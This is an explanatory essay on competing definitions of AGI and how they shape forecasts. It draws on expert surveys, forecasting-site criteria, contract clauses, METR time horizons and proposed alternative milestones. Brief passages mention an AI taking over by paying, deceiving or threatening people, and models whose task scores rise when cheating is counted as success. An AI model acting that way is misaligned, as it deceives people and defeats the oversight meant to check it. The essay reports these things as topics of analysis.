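| Hendrycks and colleagues: full marks on ten abilities of a well-educated adult | No | Combination rule: one weak ability is enough to fail |

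The last verdict is an inference because Astra has no official score, but the model's weaknesses in lasting memory and vision make it a safe one. The verdict under OpenAI's charter is awkward for Brockman because his remark fails to meet his own company's definition.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that AI was already AGI because it outperformed a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held only under definitions based on task performance. It didn't hold under those based on learning efficiency or a full range of mental abilities, and nobody had the evidence about jobs needed to apply the economic definitions. Models have improved greatly since then, but the definitions still lead to different conclusions.

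### Why disagreement grew as AI improved

Toner explains this by comparing AGI to a fuzzy cloud. From far away, a cloud looks like a single place, and pointing at it is good enough. When the best AI could only filter spam or read zip codes, "AGI" pointed toward something much more capable, and it hardly mattered which definition people had in mind. Today's systems are inside the cloud, past some people's definitions and well short of others', so the word no longer points anywhere in particular. One person may mean a chatbot that can use tools, and another an AI that could run civilization by itself.

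The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving similarly compares the situation to driving to the Bay Area. Someone leaving New York doesn't need a more exact destination. But a few miles from the end, San Francisco and San Jose are in different directions, and passengers who thought for days that they agreed on the destination may find that they had different cities in mind.

Better AI can cause more disagreement about whether AGI has arrived, even if everyone is honest, well informed and consistent. Suppose there are ten definitions of AGI and two people each choose a different one at random. If AI meets none of the ten, they always agree that AGI hasn't arrived. If it meets one, they disagree 20% of the time, and if it meets five, 56% of the time. Disagreement then falls, and disappears once AI meets all ten. The more uneven AI's abilities are, the longer the period of disagreement lasts.

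On this account, the dispute should eventually fade as AI passes through the cloud, but part of it may persist. Maudlin answered "No, of course not" when another commenter asked whether any performance could be good enough to persuade him by itself.

### Whether the concept is empty or people stretch it

Others think there was never a clear concept to disagree about. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog reply to Chen and colleagues, calls human-level intelligence a "complicated grab bag of abilities", so the answer to their question is yes in one sense and no in another. In the comments on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), one reader goes further and calls "human intelligence" incoherent. The reader imagines aliens whose favorite pastime is staring at a rock, and says people could argue forever about whether this is a game because "game" never had an exact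 definition.

But the word was useful before the aliens came, and chess was always a game. Similarly, hardly anyone thinks that a calculator or Deep Blue had human-level intelligence, and most people would say that a machine had it if it could learn and do everything a person can. The concept isn't empty, because it has clear cases at both ends. The grab bag is a good description of the problem, but it supports Toner's explanation more than it competes with it.

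Some also suspect that people with something to gain stretch the term. Huang sells the chips and Brockman sells the model, and Huang's definition disappeared between March and September. Forrester reports that Marcus called Huang's post "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". Even Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, now calls AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age.

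Chen and colleagues think industry has set the standard for human-level AI too high by demanding things that make a product profitable, such as perfect reliability, which we don't ask of an intelligent person. Their critics, Quattrociocchi and colleagues, think commercial incentives have helped to set it too low.

Money is probably not the main cause of the dispute, because people with nothing to sell also disagree. When Leiter Reports asked its readers, many of them philosophers, about the essay, the first commenter wrote that models had had human-level intelligence for more than two years. The second wrote, "No, of course not." People who comment on a blog aren't a representative sample, however.

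Commercial interest helps explain who announces AGI, when, and how confidently. It is also a reason not to let an AI company decide alone whether its product qualifies. As *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* argues, a definition that its author profits from can still be correct, but it is less suitable as a public standard.

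## How the choice of definition changes forecasts

A forecast of human-level AI depends on how fast the forecaster expects AI to improve and on what they count as human-level. People who give different dates may disagree about either one. In 2023 AI Impacts asked some AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and their combined answer was 2047. It asked others the same question about every occupation, and their combined answer was 2116.

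### Seventy years between two similar questions

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published at one of six leading AI venues. The question about tasks, which defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), received 1,714 answers, and the question about occupations, which defined full automation of labor, received 774. For both questions, the survey team told respondents to consider whether machines could do the work, not whether anyone would adopt them. Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities. The team fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and took the year in which the average reached 50% as the combined forecast.

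In all three surveys in the series, respondents predicted that full automation of labor would come decades after HLMI. Yet occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, and full automation should come at about the same time as HLMI or earlier. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes the first survey, which only 352 people answered in 2016.

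| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Grace and colleagues don't know why the two questions got different answers. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after several about particular jobs, and picturing a surgeon at work may make full automation seem further away. Some people may have thought of physical work only when they read "occupations". Others may have given the date when employers would replace everyone, although the question told them to ignore adoption. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research institute RAND, misreads the question in the same way when it describes full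 automation of labor as requiring economic deployment.

Respondents to the question about occupations also had to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. They most often named jobs in computing and mathematics, where AI has since made some of its biggest advances.

Other details of the survey changed the forecasts less than the switch from tasks to occupations did. Half of the respondents estimated probabilities for fixed years, and the rest estimated years for fixed probabilities. The first group's answers put a 50% chance of HLMI 34 years away, and the second group's put it 17 years away. Respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. The gap between the two definitions is much smaller for the dates given a 10% chance, which were 2027 for HLMI and 2037 for full automation of labor.

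Another of the survey's results is a reason not to take 2047 too literally. The combined forecast for machines solving long-standing open problems in mathematics was 27 years away, or about 2050, which is three years after they would supposedly be able to do every task. These dates are inconsistent, although different groups answered the two questions, so no individual necessarily contradicted themselves.

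Other surveys use the abbreviation HLMI for different milestones. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey that defined it as machines that do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them in 2019. Machines could meet that definition and still be worse than people at thousands of tasks. In the surveys by Grace and colleagues, being worse at any one of those tasks would rule out HLMI.

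### Surveys and panels since 2024

AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 AI researchers again in December 2024. Their median estimate was that AI wouldn't solve an open mathematics problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). An OpenAI model solved one of those problems, Navier–Stokes, in September 2026, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that VentureBeat reported in November settled another. This milestone's meaning is hard to dispute, so the estimate was off by 28 years almost entirely because researchers misjudged how fast AI would improve.

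*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Karger, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) reports forecasts from a group of experts who are surveyed regularly. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially assist in solving one, by 2040. The forecast is this high partly because the definition counts assistance, which is easier than solving a problem outright. The experts disagreed widely, with a quarter giving a chance of at least 81% and another quarter giving 30% or less.

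About half of the variation in forecasts across all the panel's questions came from disagreement between experts, and the other half came from each expert's own uncertainty. The experts all answered the same written questions, so a better definition of AGI would do little to reduce either. RAND's review also concludes that definitions explain only some of the disagreement about AGI. People with similar training who work in the same organization and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions.

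LEAP asked about AGI directly in the spring of 2026. As the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) explains, the system has to be commercially available and meet two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks.
- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor.

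The standard is human performance in 2025, so it doesn't rise as AI helps professionals improve. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a one-in-four chance of 2039 or earlier. Superforecasters, who have excellent records on earlier questions, gave 2047.

The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. Someone who held both median views would give AGI only a 40% chance of arriving by 2050, and a 50% chance by the late 2050s.

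LEAP's definition is easier to meet than HLMI in most respects. It leaves out physical work, lets the machine fail at one task in ten and allows it to cost five times as much as a human, though it compares the machine with a more capable human. Yet LEAP's date is 2050, three years after the 2047 that AI researchers gave for HLMI in 2023. If definitions explained most of the disagreement, we might expect LEAP's date to be well before 2047. LEAP's respondents may expect slower progress, or they may have allowed extra time for a commercial release and for the panel to agree.

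### How forecasting questions fix a definition

Metaculus is a website where people forecast events and earn points for accuracy. To score forecasts, it gives each question resolution criteria, which are written conditions for deciding whether the event has happened. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) requires a single system to meet four such conditions.

| Condition | Status |
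|---|---|
| Pass a typed Turing test hard enough to win the Loebner Prize's silver medal | GPT-4.5 met it, according to Ethan Mollick |
| Score 90% on Winograd schemas, which ask what a pronoun refers to | GPT-3 met it, according to Mollick |
| Reach the 75th percentile in the mathematics part of the SAT, using only images of the pages | GPT-4 met it, according to Mollick |
| Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Still outstanding in February 2026 |

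A Winograd schema is a sentence like "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", where a reader needs common sense to tell that "it" is the trophy. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports the post in which Mollick gave his tally. He credited three different models, while the question requires one system to do everything. However, a current model could almost certainly meet the first three conditions by itself. The Turing test is the least certain, because a short chat with an ordinary judge is easier to pass than an interrogation by an expert.

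The Atari game was a sensible choice in 2020 because its rewards are so far apart that programs learning by trial and error needed a huge amount of practice. Few AI developers now have a reason to test a language model on it. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* describes an attempt with Operator, OpenAI's early agent for using a computer, and concludes that it met the condition's original intent but struggled with the exact challenge. GPT-6 Astra, which nearly solved the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, would probably do much better, though its ARC-AGI-3 result doesn't demonstrate this.

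All four conditions have to hold, so the question stays open until a system meets the last one. If AI can already meet it, the remaining wait depends on when somebody tests it. If there were a 25% chance each year of a proper attempt, the median wait would be about two and a half years, and during that time the forecast would not measure AI's abilities. Instead of a test, Metaculus (2023) also accepts a confident and credible statement from the developer that its system meets the criteria. In a dispute, the question's author and two AI experts vote.

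Forecasters already take such technicalities into account. When someone opened the betting market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, Metaculus's estimate for weak AGI was October 18, 2025. One user bet against it, citing the Atari game and the requirement for a single system. Days after that date passed, Metaculus's estimate was October 17, 2027.

Metaculus's stronger question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, also has four conditions:

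- Pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges ask hard questions and can send images and audio.
- Assemble a detailed scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions, using suitable robot hardware.
- Answer 90% of the questions correctly in a large multiple-choice exam, with at least 75% in every subject.
- Solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt.

Current models probably meet the two exam conditions, but nobody has shown one that meets the other two. In October 2025 the median forecast on Metaculus was June 2033, with a displayed range of October 2028 to June 2045. Someone who expects AI to do all office work by 2028 could still answer 2040 without contradicting themselves, because the question also requires the AI to assemble a model car.

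RAND's review argues that questions like these give earlier dates than expert surveys because their targets are narrower and so easier to reach. That is plausible for the exam conditions, but the Atari game shows that a narrow target can also delay the date. LEAP avoids obsolete tests by asking its panelists whether AGI exists, but the meaning of its question can change if the panelists come to interpret "outperform" differently.

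### What current forecasts refer to

The *State of AI Report*, which the investor Nathan Benaich publishes every autumn, ended its October 2026 edition with nine predictions for the next twelve months. The last was "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that it is the only one without a definition. The report grades its predictions each year, and it judged two of the previous year's ten correct, five partly correct and three wrong. It requires a prediction with several conditions to meet all of them, but "AGI 2027" states none. By the standard of Chen and colleagues, AGI had already arrived when Benaich made the prediction, while most LEAP experts would expect it to arrive decades after 2027.

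Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis, two of the founders of DeepMind, attach different definitions to their forecasts of AGI. Digg's *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026) reports that Legg gave the 65% figure in November as a provisional estimate. By minimal AGI, Legg means an agent that can do the kinds of cognitive tasks people can typically do. He reserves "full AGI" for a system that can do whatever human minds can. According to The Free Press Journal's *"It's Soon"* (2026), Hassabis expects AGI within two to three years and means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. One test he has proposed sets a much higher bar than matching a typical person: whether a system trained only on what was known in 1911 could derive general relativity, as Einstein did.

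| Forecast | What has to exist | When |
|---|---|---|
| *State of AI Report*, October 2026 | "AGI", undefined | 2027 |
| Legg, November 2026 | AI that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can | 65% chance before 2028 |
| Hassabis, October 2026 | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | Within two to three years |
| Metaculus's stronger question, October 2025 | AI that passes four tests, one of them robotic | Median of June 2033 |
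| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | AI that beats top professionals at nearly all desk work, at up to five times the cost | Median of 2050, if before 2100 |

Legg's and Hassabis's dates are compatible. Any system that meets Hassabis's definition also meets Legg's, so a consistent forecaster has to expect minimal AGI first or at the same time. The two forecasts leave strikingly little time between AI that matches an ordinary mind and AI that matches Einstein's.

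Definitions explain much less of the gap between Hassabis and LEAP. An AI with every human cognitive ability should be able to do desk work at LEAP's standard, yet the forecast dates are about two decades apart. Waiting for a lower price and a commercial release might account for several years. Most of the rest must be disagreement about how fast AI will progress.

Todd's review of recent forecasts gives some reason to take the earlier dates seriously. Over the 18 months to October 2026, superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most, and experts underestimated it too. Leaders of AI companies were only a little too optimistic. What they expected in six months typically took six to 18. Stretching Hassabis's forecast in the same proportion gives 2028 to 2035. But 18 months is a short record, and Todd mostly checked forecasts of measurable things like benchmark scores and revenue,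 which are easier to extrapolate than the arrival of AGI.

### Effects that arrive before the milestone

In the earlier example of three abilities, the strictest rule gave a date almost three years later than the loosest. AI Impacts warned in *Human-Level AI* (2014) that, because of such gaps, predictions about human-level AI may come true before any system is technically human-level.

One expected effect of human-level AI has arguably arrived before HLMI, which is still some way off. People have long expected human-level AI to make great discoveries, and AI has already contributed to some of the most important mathematics of the century. The predicted economic upheaval has not followed, and Todd notes that AI has had no large effect on employment or GDP so far. Because these effects can arrive at different times, a government that planned for all of them around a single date would have prepared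 too late for the advances in mathematics and could prepare too early for unemployment.

The date matters because preparation takes time. A government that wanted ten years to redesign its schools and welfare system before the median date in the 2023 survey would start in 2037 if it used HLMI and in 2106 if it used full automation of labor. Yet both definitions require machines to be better than people at everything. If machines could do 80% of jobs and people were still better at the rest, most workers would need help before either milestone arrived.

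Late milestones are even less useful for forecasting when AI will have dangerous abilities. A system that excels at breaking into computer networks is dangerous even if it can't cut hair. One reader of AI Impacts' summary of the 2023 survey objected that AI could kill everyone before anyone observed HLMI or full automation of labor. RAND's review also predicts that some dangerous capabilities will come before AGI, however people define it, and notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind tie safety measures to specific capabilities for this reason.

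Other effects may come long after the milestone. The review distinguishes when a capability first exists, when it is widely used, and when society measurably changes. American factories took two to four decades to get large productivity gains from electricity after they began to adopt it. Software spreads faster, so AI may not take as long. But a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

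### Separating progress from meaning

A forecaster can separate uncertainty about the date from uncertainty about the definition by first giving a date for each definition and then asking which definition people have in mind. The numbers below are invented. The weight is the chance that someone who hears "human-level AI" is thinking of that definition, and the standard deviation measures how unsure the forecaster is about the date.

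| Definition | Expected year | Standard deviation | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the cognitive tasks an ordinary adult can do | 2029 | 2 years | 1/3 |
| Beats the typical specialist at nearly all desk work | 2035 | 5 years | 1/3 |
| Does every task, physical work included, at human cost | 2047 | 10 years | 1/3 |

The weighted average is 2037. We can use the variance, the square of the standard deviation, to see how much of the uncertainty comes from each of the two sources, because their variances add up to the total.

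- **Progress.** The average variance within a definition is (2² + 5² + 10²) / 3 = 43.
- **Meaning.** The three expected years are 8 years before, 2 years before and 10 years after the average, so the variance between definitions is (8² + 2² + 10²) / 3 = 56.

The total variance is 99, which gives a standard deviation of about 10 years. In this example, 57% of the variance comes from uncertainty about what the words mean. If the listener says they meant desk work, the forecast changes from 2037, give or take 10 years, to 2035, give or take 5, although nobody has learned anything about AI.

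Two people who agree about what machines will be able to do, and when, can also forecast different dates for human-level AI because they weight the definitions differently. Suppose both accept every date in the table, but one gives the definitions weights of 60%, 30% and 10%, and the other gives them 10%, 30% and 60%. The first expects human-level AI in about 2033 and the second in about 2042.

The average is also a poor guide to action, since 2037 is eight years late for the easiest definition and ten years early for the hardest. Publishing all three dates makes more sense. An average is reasonable only if the definitions are different wordings of one event. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* treats the 2023 survey this way, giving equal weight to the questions about tasks and occupations. In the combined answers, the median expert thinks full automation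 is 20% likely by 2048 and 80% likely by 2103. That is a fair summary if the 69-year gap came from the wording alone, but it mixes forecasts of different things if people who read "occupations" were thinking of robots or of actual layoffs.

Two forecasters can find out which kind of disagreement they have by predicting the same specific events, such as next year's score on a particular test. If their predictions match but their AGI dates don't, they may mean different things by AGI or disagree about what the test shows. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the example of Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, whose median for AGI was once around 2031, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that AGI is several decades away. A crucial difference between them is how far they trust benchmarks as a sign of progress toward HLMI. Lifland's group now also forecasts a narrower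 event, the point when the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*).

Among the forecasters Epoch AI studied, those who expected HLMI before 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later. So at least some of their disagreement was about how fast AI would improve, not only about how to define HLMI.

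## Milestones proposed in place of human level

For several years, OpenAI's contract with Microsoft provided that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces how the companies tried to make this condition precise.

OpenAI's charter was too vague to settle a dispute between two companies. In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that, under an unpublished agreement from 2023, AGI would have arrived only when OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in total profits, the most that its earliest investors were entitled to. This definition avoids comparing AI with people, but it measures commercial success rather than what an AI can do. Google's parent company made about $100 billion in profit in 2024, mostly from advertising, while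 an AI that could do every job might earn little if several companies sold equally good ones and competed on price.

In October 2025, OpenAI announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI (OpenAI, 2025). If the panel confirmed AGI, OpenAI would stop paying Microsoft a share of its revenue, so the two companies had opposing financial interests in the verdict. The announcement included no criteria for the panel to apply. In February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI confirmed that these terms still held.

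In April, Microsoft (2026) announced fixed terms instead. OpenAI will pay Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and Microsoft keeps a license to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. The announcement doesn't mention AGI, but Willison and Quartz (2026) both infer that the AGI condition has ended, and the wording is hard to read any other way.

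Four months later, OpenAI's president ended a press briefing about GPT-6 Astra with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Franzen (2026). Under the October terms, a formal declaration of AGI would have sent the question to the panel, but by September no revenue payment depended on the answer.

Dates work as milestones in a contract that only has to divide money, but they don't help anyone who wants to know when AI will transform the economy or become dangerous. Toner thinks AGI has become too fuzzy a term to use and recommends naming the specific development that you expect to cause the change.

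### Transformative AI

In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, who then led the foundation Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. This milestone depends on AI's effect on the world, so it doesn't require comparing a machine with a person. A machine with every human ability wouldn't qualify if nobody used it, but thousands of narrow programs would if together they changed the economy enough.

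Forecasters sometimes quantify this, for example as growth in world output of 25% a year. At that rate the economy would double about every three years, compared with every 23 years at 3%. Toner is wary of such measures because some of the people who have thought most about the subject expect huge changes that may not show up in economic statistics. She finds physical signs, such as energy use, more helpful.

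AI could become transformative just by getting cheaper. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), estimates that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload will fall at least fourfold a year if current trends continue. At that rate, a workload that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and less than $1,000 in ten. Almost anyone could then afford runs like the one that solved the Navier–Stokes problem, even if the best models stopped improving.

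The definition is of little use as a warning, however, because people can be sure that a transition is on the scale of the industrial revolution only once it is well under way. There may also be no single transition to put a date on. Genewein and colleagues think a series of large changes may be a better picture than one step.

### Automated AI research

Toner suggests that people who predict an explosion of progress should use the full automation of AI research as their milestone. If AI can improve AI without human help, each improvement can speed up the next. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, notes in *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* that in some economic models, progress that would take many years at the current rate would take only months.

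The word "full" matters because human speed limits a research project as long as people do any of the work. If AI does its part instantly and people do the rest at their usual pace, the project goes twice as fast when AI does half the work, and ten times as fast when it does 90%.

OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. In September, its *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached an earlier stage, an automated "research intern" that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In November, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that, without human help, OpenAI's agents finished only 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. Both statements can be true, because a system can complete some long tasks under direction and still fail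 at about half of the shorter ones alone. A milestone based on what a system "can" do therefore needs to specify a success rate.

Outsiders also have trouble checking what happens inside a company. Anthropic gave METR extensive access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR found that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic.

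*TasteVal* tests how well a model chooses experiments and interprets the results, which is one part of research. The model proposes experiments, a fixed coding agent runs them, and both models and human experts get up to 40 hours on one high-end chip. If the best expert needed 20 hours of chip time to reach a result and the model needs 10, the model's "compute multiplier" is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts' runs, including their pay.

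The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, after doubling every 14 months before that. The quality of their final results, regardless of chip time, has doubled every 14.6 months throughout. The recent acceleration is therefore in how quickly models reach a good result.

*TasteVal* doesn't test the choice of which problem to work on, and its tasks come with a clear score to aim for. When the researchers withheld the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few tasks this could be chance. They also labeled 540 of the models' submissions and found no component new to the literature. The experts' submissions had none either, so this is weak evidence that people are more original.

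The scale uses people only to mark where human level is. If the unit were GPT-4 instead of an expert, every multiplier would change by the same factor and the doubling time would stay the same. Full automation doesn't require comparing AI's ability with people's either, since it depends on whether the work can go on without people.

### Dangerous abilities and self-sufficiency

AI companies set thresholds for particular dangerous abilities and add safeguards when a model crosses one. Huxiu's *OpenAI发布GPT-6 Astra，称其具备AGI级能力并开启新时代* (2026) reports that Astra was the first model OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, and that it found two previously unknown security flaws in internal tests. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework reserved this rating for models that could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, a standard that involves no comparison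 with people.

Thresholds for biological weapons often refer to people, because they concern how much a model helps a novice. But the comparison is between novices with the model and novices without it, so the model doesn't have to match human ability.

Evaluators can also reintroduce human performance when they apply a threshold. In 2025 METR judged OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be a low-risk improvement over earlier models, based partly on evidence that it succeeded half the time at tasks that take a person about 2 hours and 42 minutes.

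A list of thresholds covers only the dangers somebody thought to include. Toner also suggests a broader milestone, self-sufficient AI, which would no longer need people for energy, chips or anything else and could therefore dispense with them. A system could be better than everyone at desk work and still not reach this milestone, because it would need mines, factories and repair services that run without people.

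Self-sufficiency matters most to those who fear that AI could kill everyone and keep running without people. An AI could take over in other ways before reaching this milestone, because it could get the human help it still needed by paying, deceiving or threatening people. Self-sufficiency is also hard to test without removing all the workers from power stations and chip factories to see what fails.

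### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a cofounder of the Future of Life Institute, defines AGI as a combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. Many existing systems have one or two of these. AlphaFold is extremely good at predicting the shapes of proteins, but it is narrow and not autonomous. A driverless taxi is autonomous but narrow, and a chatbot that only answers questions is general but not autonomous. Aguirre wants society to keep developing such systems as tools but not to build ones that combine all three.

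Aguirre agrees that there is no single human level. But *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, a chapter of his essay on the subject, still ranks AI by comparison with people:

- Human-competitive AI performs a range of tasks at the average human level.
- Expert-competitive AI performs most tasks at expert level, with limited autonomy.
- Full AGI autonomously performs roughly all intellectual tasks at or above expert level.
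- Superintelligence outperforms the combined expertise of humanity.

The intelligence part of the scheme therefore depends on a reference human, as other definitions of AGI do. The autonomy part has a different problem because it depends partly on the harness. The same model can answer single questions in one harness and work by itself for days in another, so a customer could turn a permitted tool into a forbidden AGI by changing only the harness.

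### Ladders for single fields

A milestone can also cover a single field. The engineering body SAE International grades driving automation from level 0 to level 5, mostly by what the person in the car still has to do. At level 2 someone must watch the road, and at level 4 the car needs no driver within a limited area, as with Waymo's taxis. Only level 5 is defined by comparison with human ability, since the car must be able to drive wherever a typically skilled person could.

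Epoch AI has separate scales for mathematics and software engineering. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Jaeho Lee reports that Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. These scales allow comparisons between models without reference to people, but they have no built-in thresholds, so someone has to decide which score counts as a milestone and why.

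It is also unclear how large a difference in ability the gap between two scores represents. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no measure of AI ability has equal units. One degree Celsius is the same difference in temperature anywhere on a thermometer, but a rise from 160 to 165 on an AI index could be a larger or smaller improvement than a rise from 165 to 170.

### Time horizons

METR's time horizons do have a natural unit, an hour of human work. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks and averaged the times of those who succeeded. It then gave AI models the same tasks and fitted a curve to show how their success rate falls as tasks get longer. The curve has the form

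*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵏ)

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the 50% time horizon and *k* controls how steeply success falls. The horizon is not how long the AI works, since a model may finish a ten-hour task in minutes.

In February 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 14.5 hours for 50% success and 63 minutes for 80%. Those two points give a *k* of about 0.53, and extending the curve would put the 99% horizon at about nine seconds. This is a long extrapolation, and METR doesn't report horizons at such high success rates. But it shows that an AI can have a 50% horizon of nearly two working days and still be far from dependable.

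Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gave Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about 12 hours at 50% success, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Later estimates depend heavily on the conditions.

| System and conditions | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 50% success, cheating counted as failure | 11.3 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 50% success, cheating counted as success | Over 270 hours |
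| GPT-6 Astra, METR's updated tasks | About a working week |
| GPT-6 Astra, 50% success, no written reasoning, different tasks | Probably 15 to 40 minutes |

The figures for Sol come from *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (eWEEK, 2026), and Astra's short horizon comes from *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports the working-week horizon and a doubling time of 3.6 months. At that pace, horizons would grow from a working week to a working year in about 20 months, or by the middle of 2028. METR's account of the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), warns that these abilities are also getting harder to measure.

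Results on METR's tasks may not carry over to ordinary work. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR cautions that its tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and that they are "cleaner" than most jobs, which involve other people and results that no program can grade. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new AI tests for its November update, METR's staff found none of the tests useful.

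Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares benchmark projections with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At 80% success, the projected horizon for the best models in September was 26.7 hours, while the in-house horizons were about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, which are 133 and 177 times shorter. When Naam compares the same models, the gaps shrink to 33 and 41 times. Some of the gap may come from impossible requests, because no system can reach 80% success if more than a fifth of the tasks staff give it can't be done.

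Time horizons are measured by how long tasks take people, so longer tasks require more human work to time. The original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR (2026). Having three experts each do 50 month-long tasks would take 150 months of skilled work. METR can estimate the times instead, and Cotra notes that it already does so for many long tasks, but AI is then compared with a guess about how long people would take.

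### Superintelligence and groups of experts

Milestones beyond human level usually still use people as the reference point. *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes one definition under which superintelligence must be at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

Genewein and colleagues define AGI as AI at the median human level on most cognitive tasks, but they measure superintelligence against large groups of experts. They require a superintelligence to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and to do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. They fix the technology because people become more capable as their tools improve. Without a limit, the experts could build a superintelligence themselves and have it solve the problem.

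Nobody could run this comparison directly, so a judge would have to imagine the human result. With 20,000 experts, one problem would take 200,000 person-years of work, which would cost $20 billion at $100,000 per person per year. The comparison is still useful for showing how large a step the researchers have in mind.

They also considered calling a system superintelligent once a large group of people could no longer improve its performance. This test would compare the system working alone with the system helped by people, so it wouldn't need a human baseline fixed at a particular year. They rejected it partly because people might keep using AI to improve their own abilities, which would make the standard harder to meet.

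### Universal intelligence

In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a measure of intelligence that doesn't use people as a standard. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) points out that it applies equally to people and machines. An agent's score is its average performance across every environment that a computer program could produce:

*Υ*(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) · *V*(*π*, *μ*)

Here *π* is the agent and *μ* is an environment, such as a maze or a game. *V* is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, scaled to between 0 and 1. *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment, and the sum runs over all computable environments that give rewards. Simpler environments count for more, so one with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program about 1/1,000,000.

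The score can't be computed, partly because no program can calculate *K* in every case. If one could, someone could use it to write a search program that goes through environments in order and produces the first one whose shortest program is longer than a million bits. But the search program might itself be only a few thousand bits long, and it produces that environment, which contradicts the claim that the shortest program for it is longer than a million bits.

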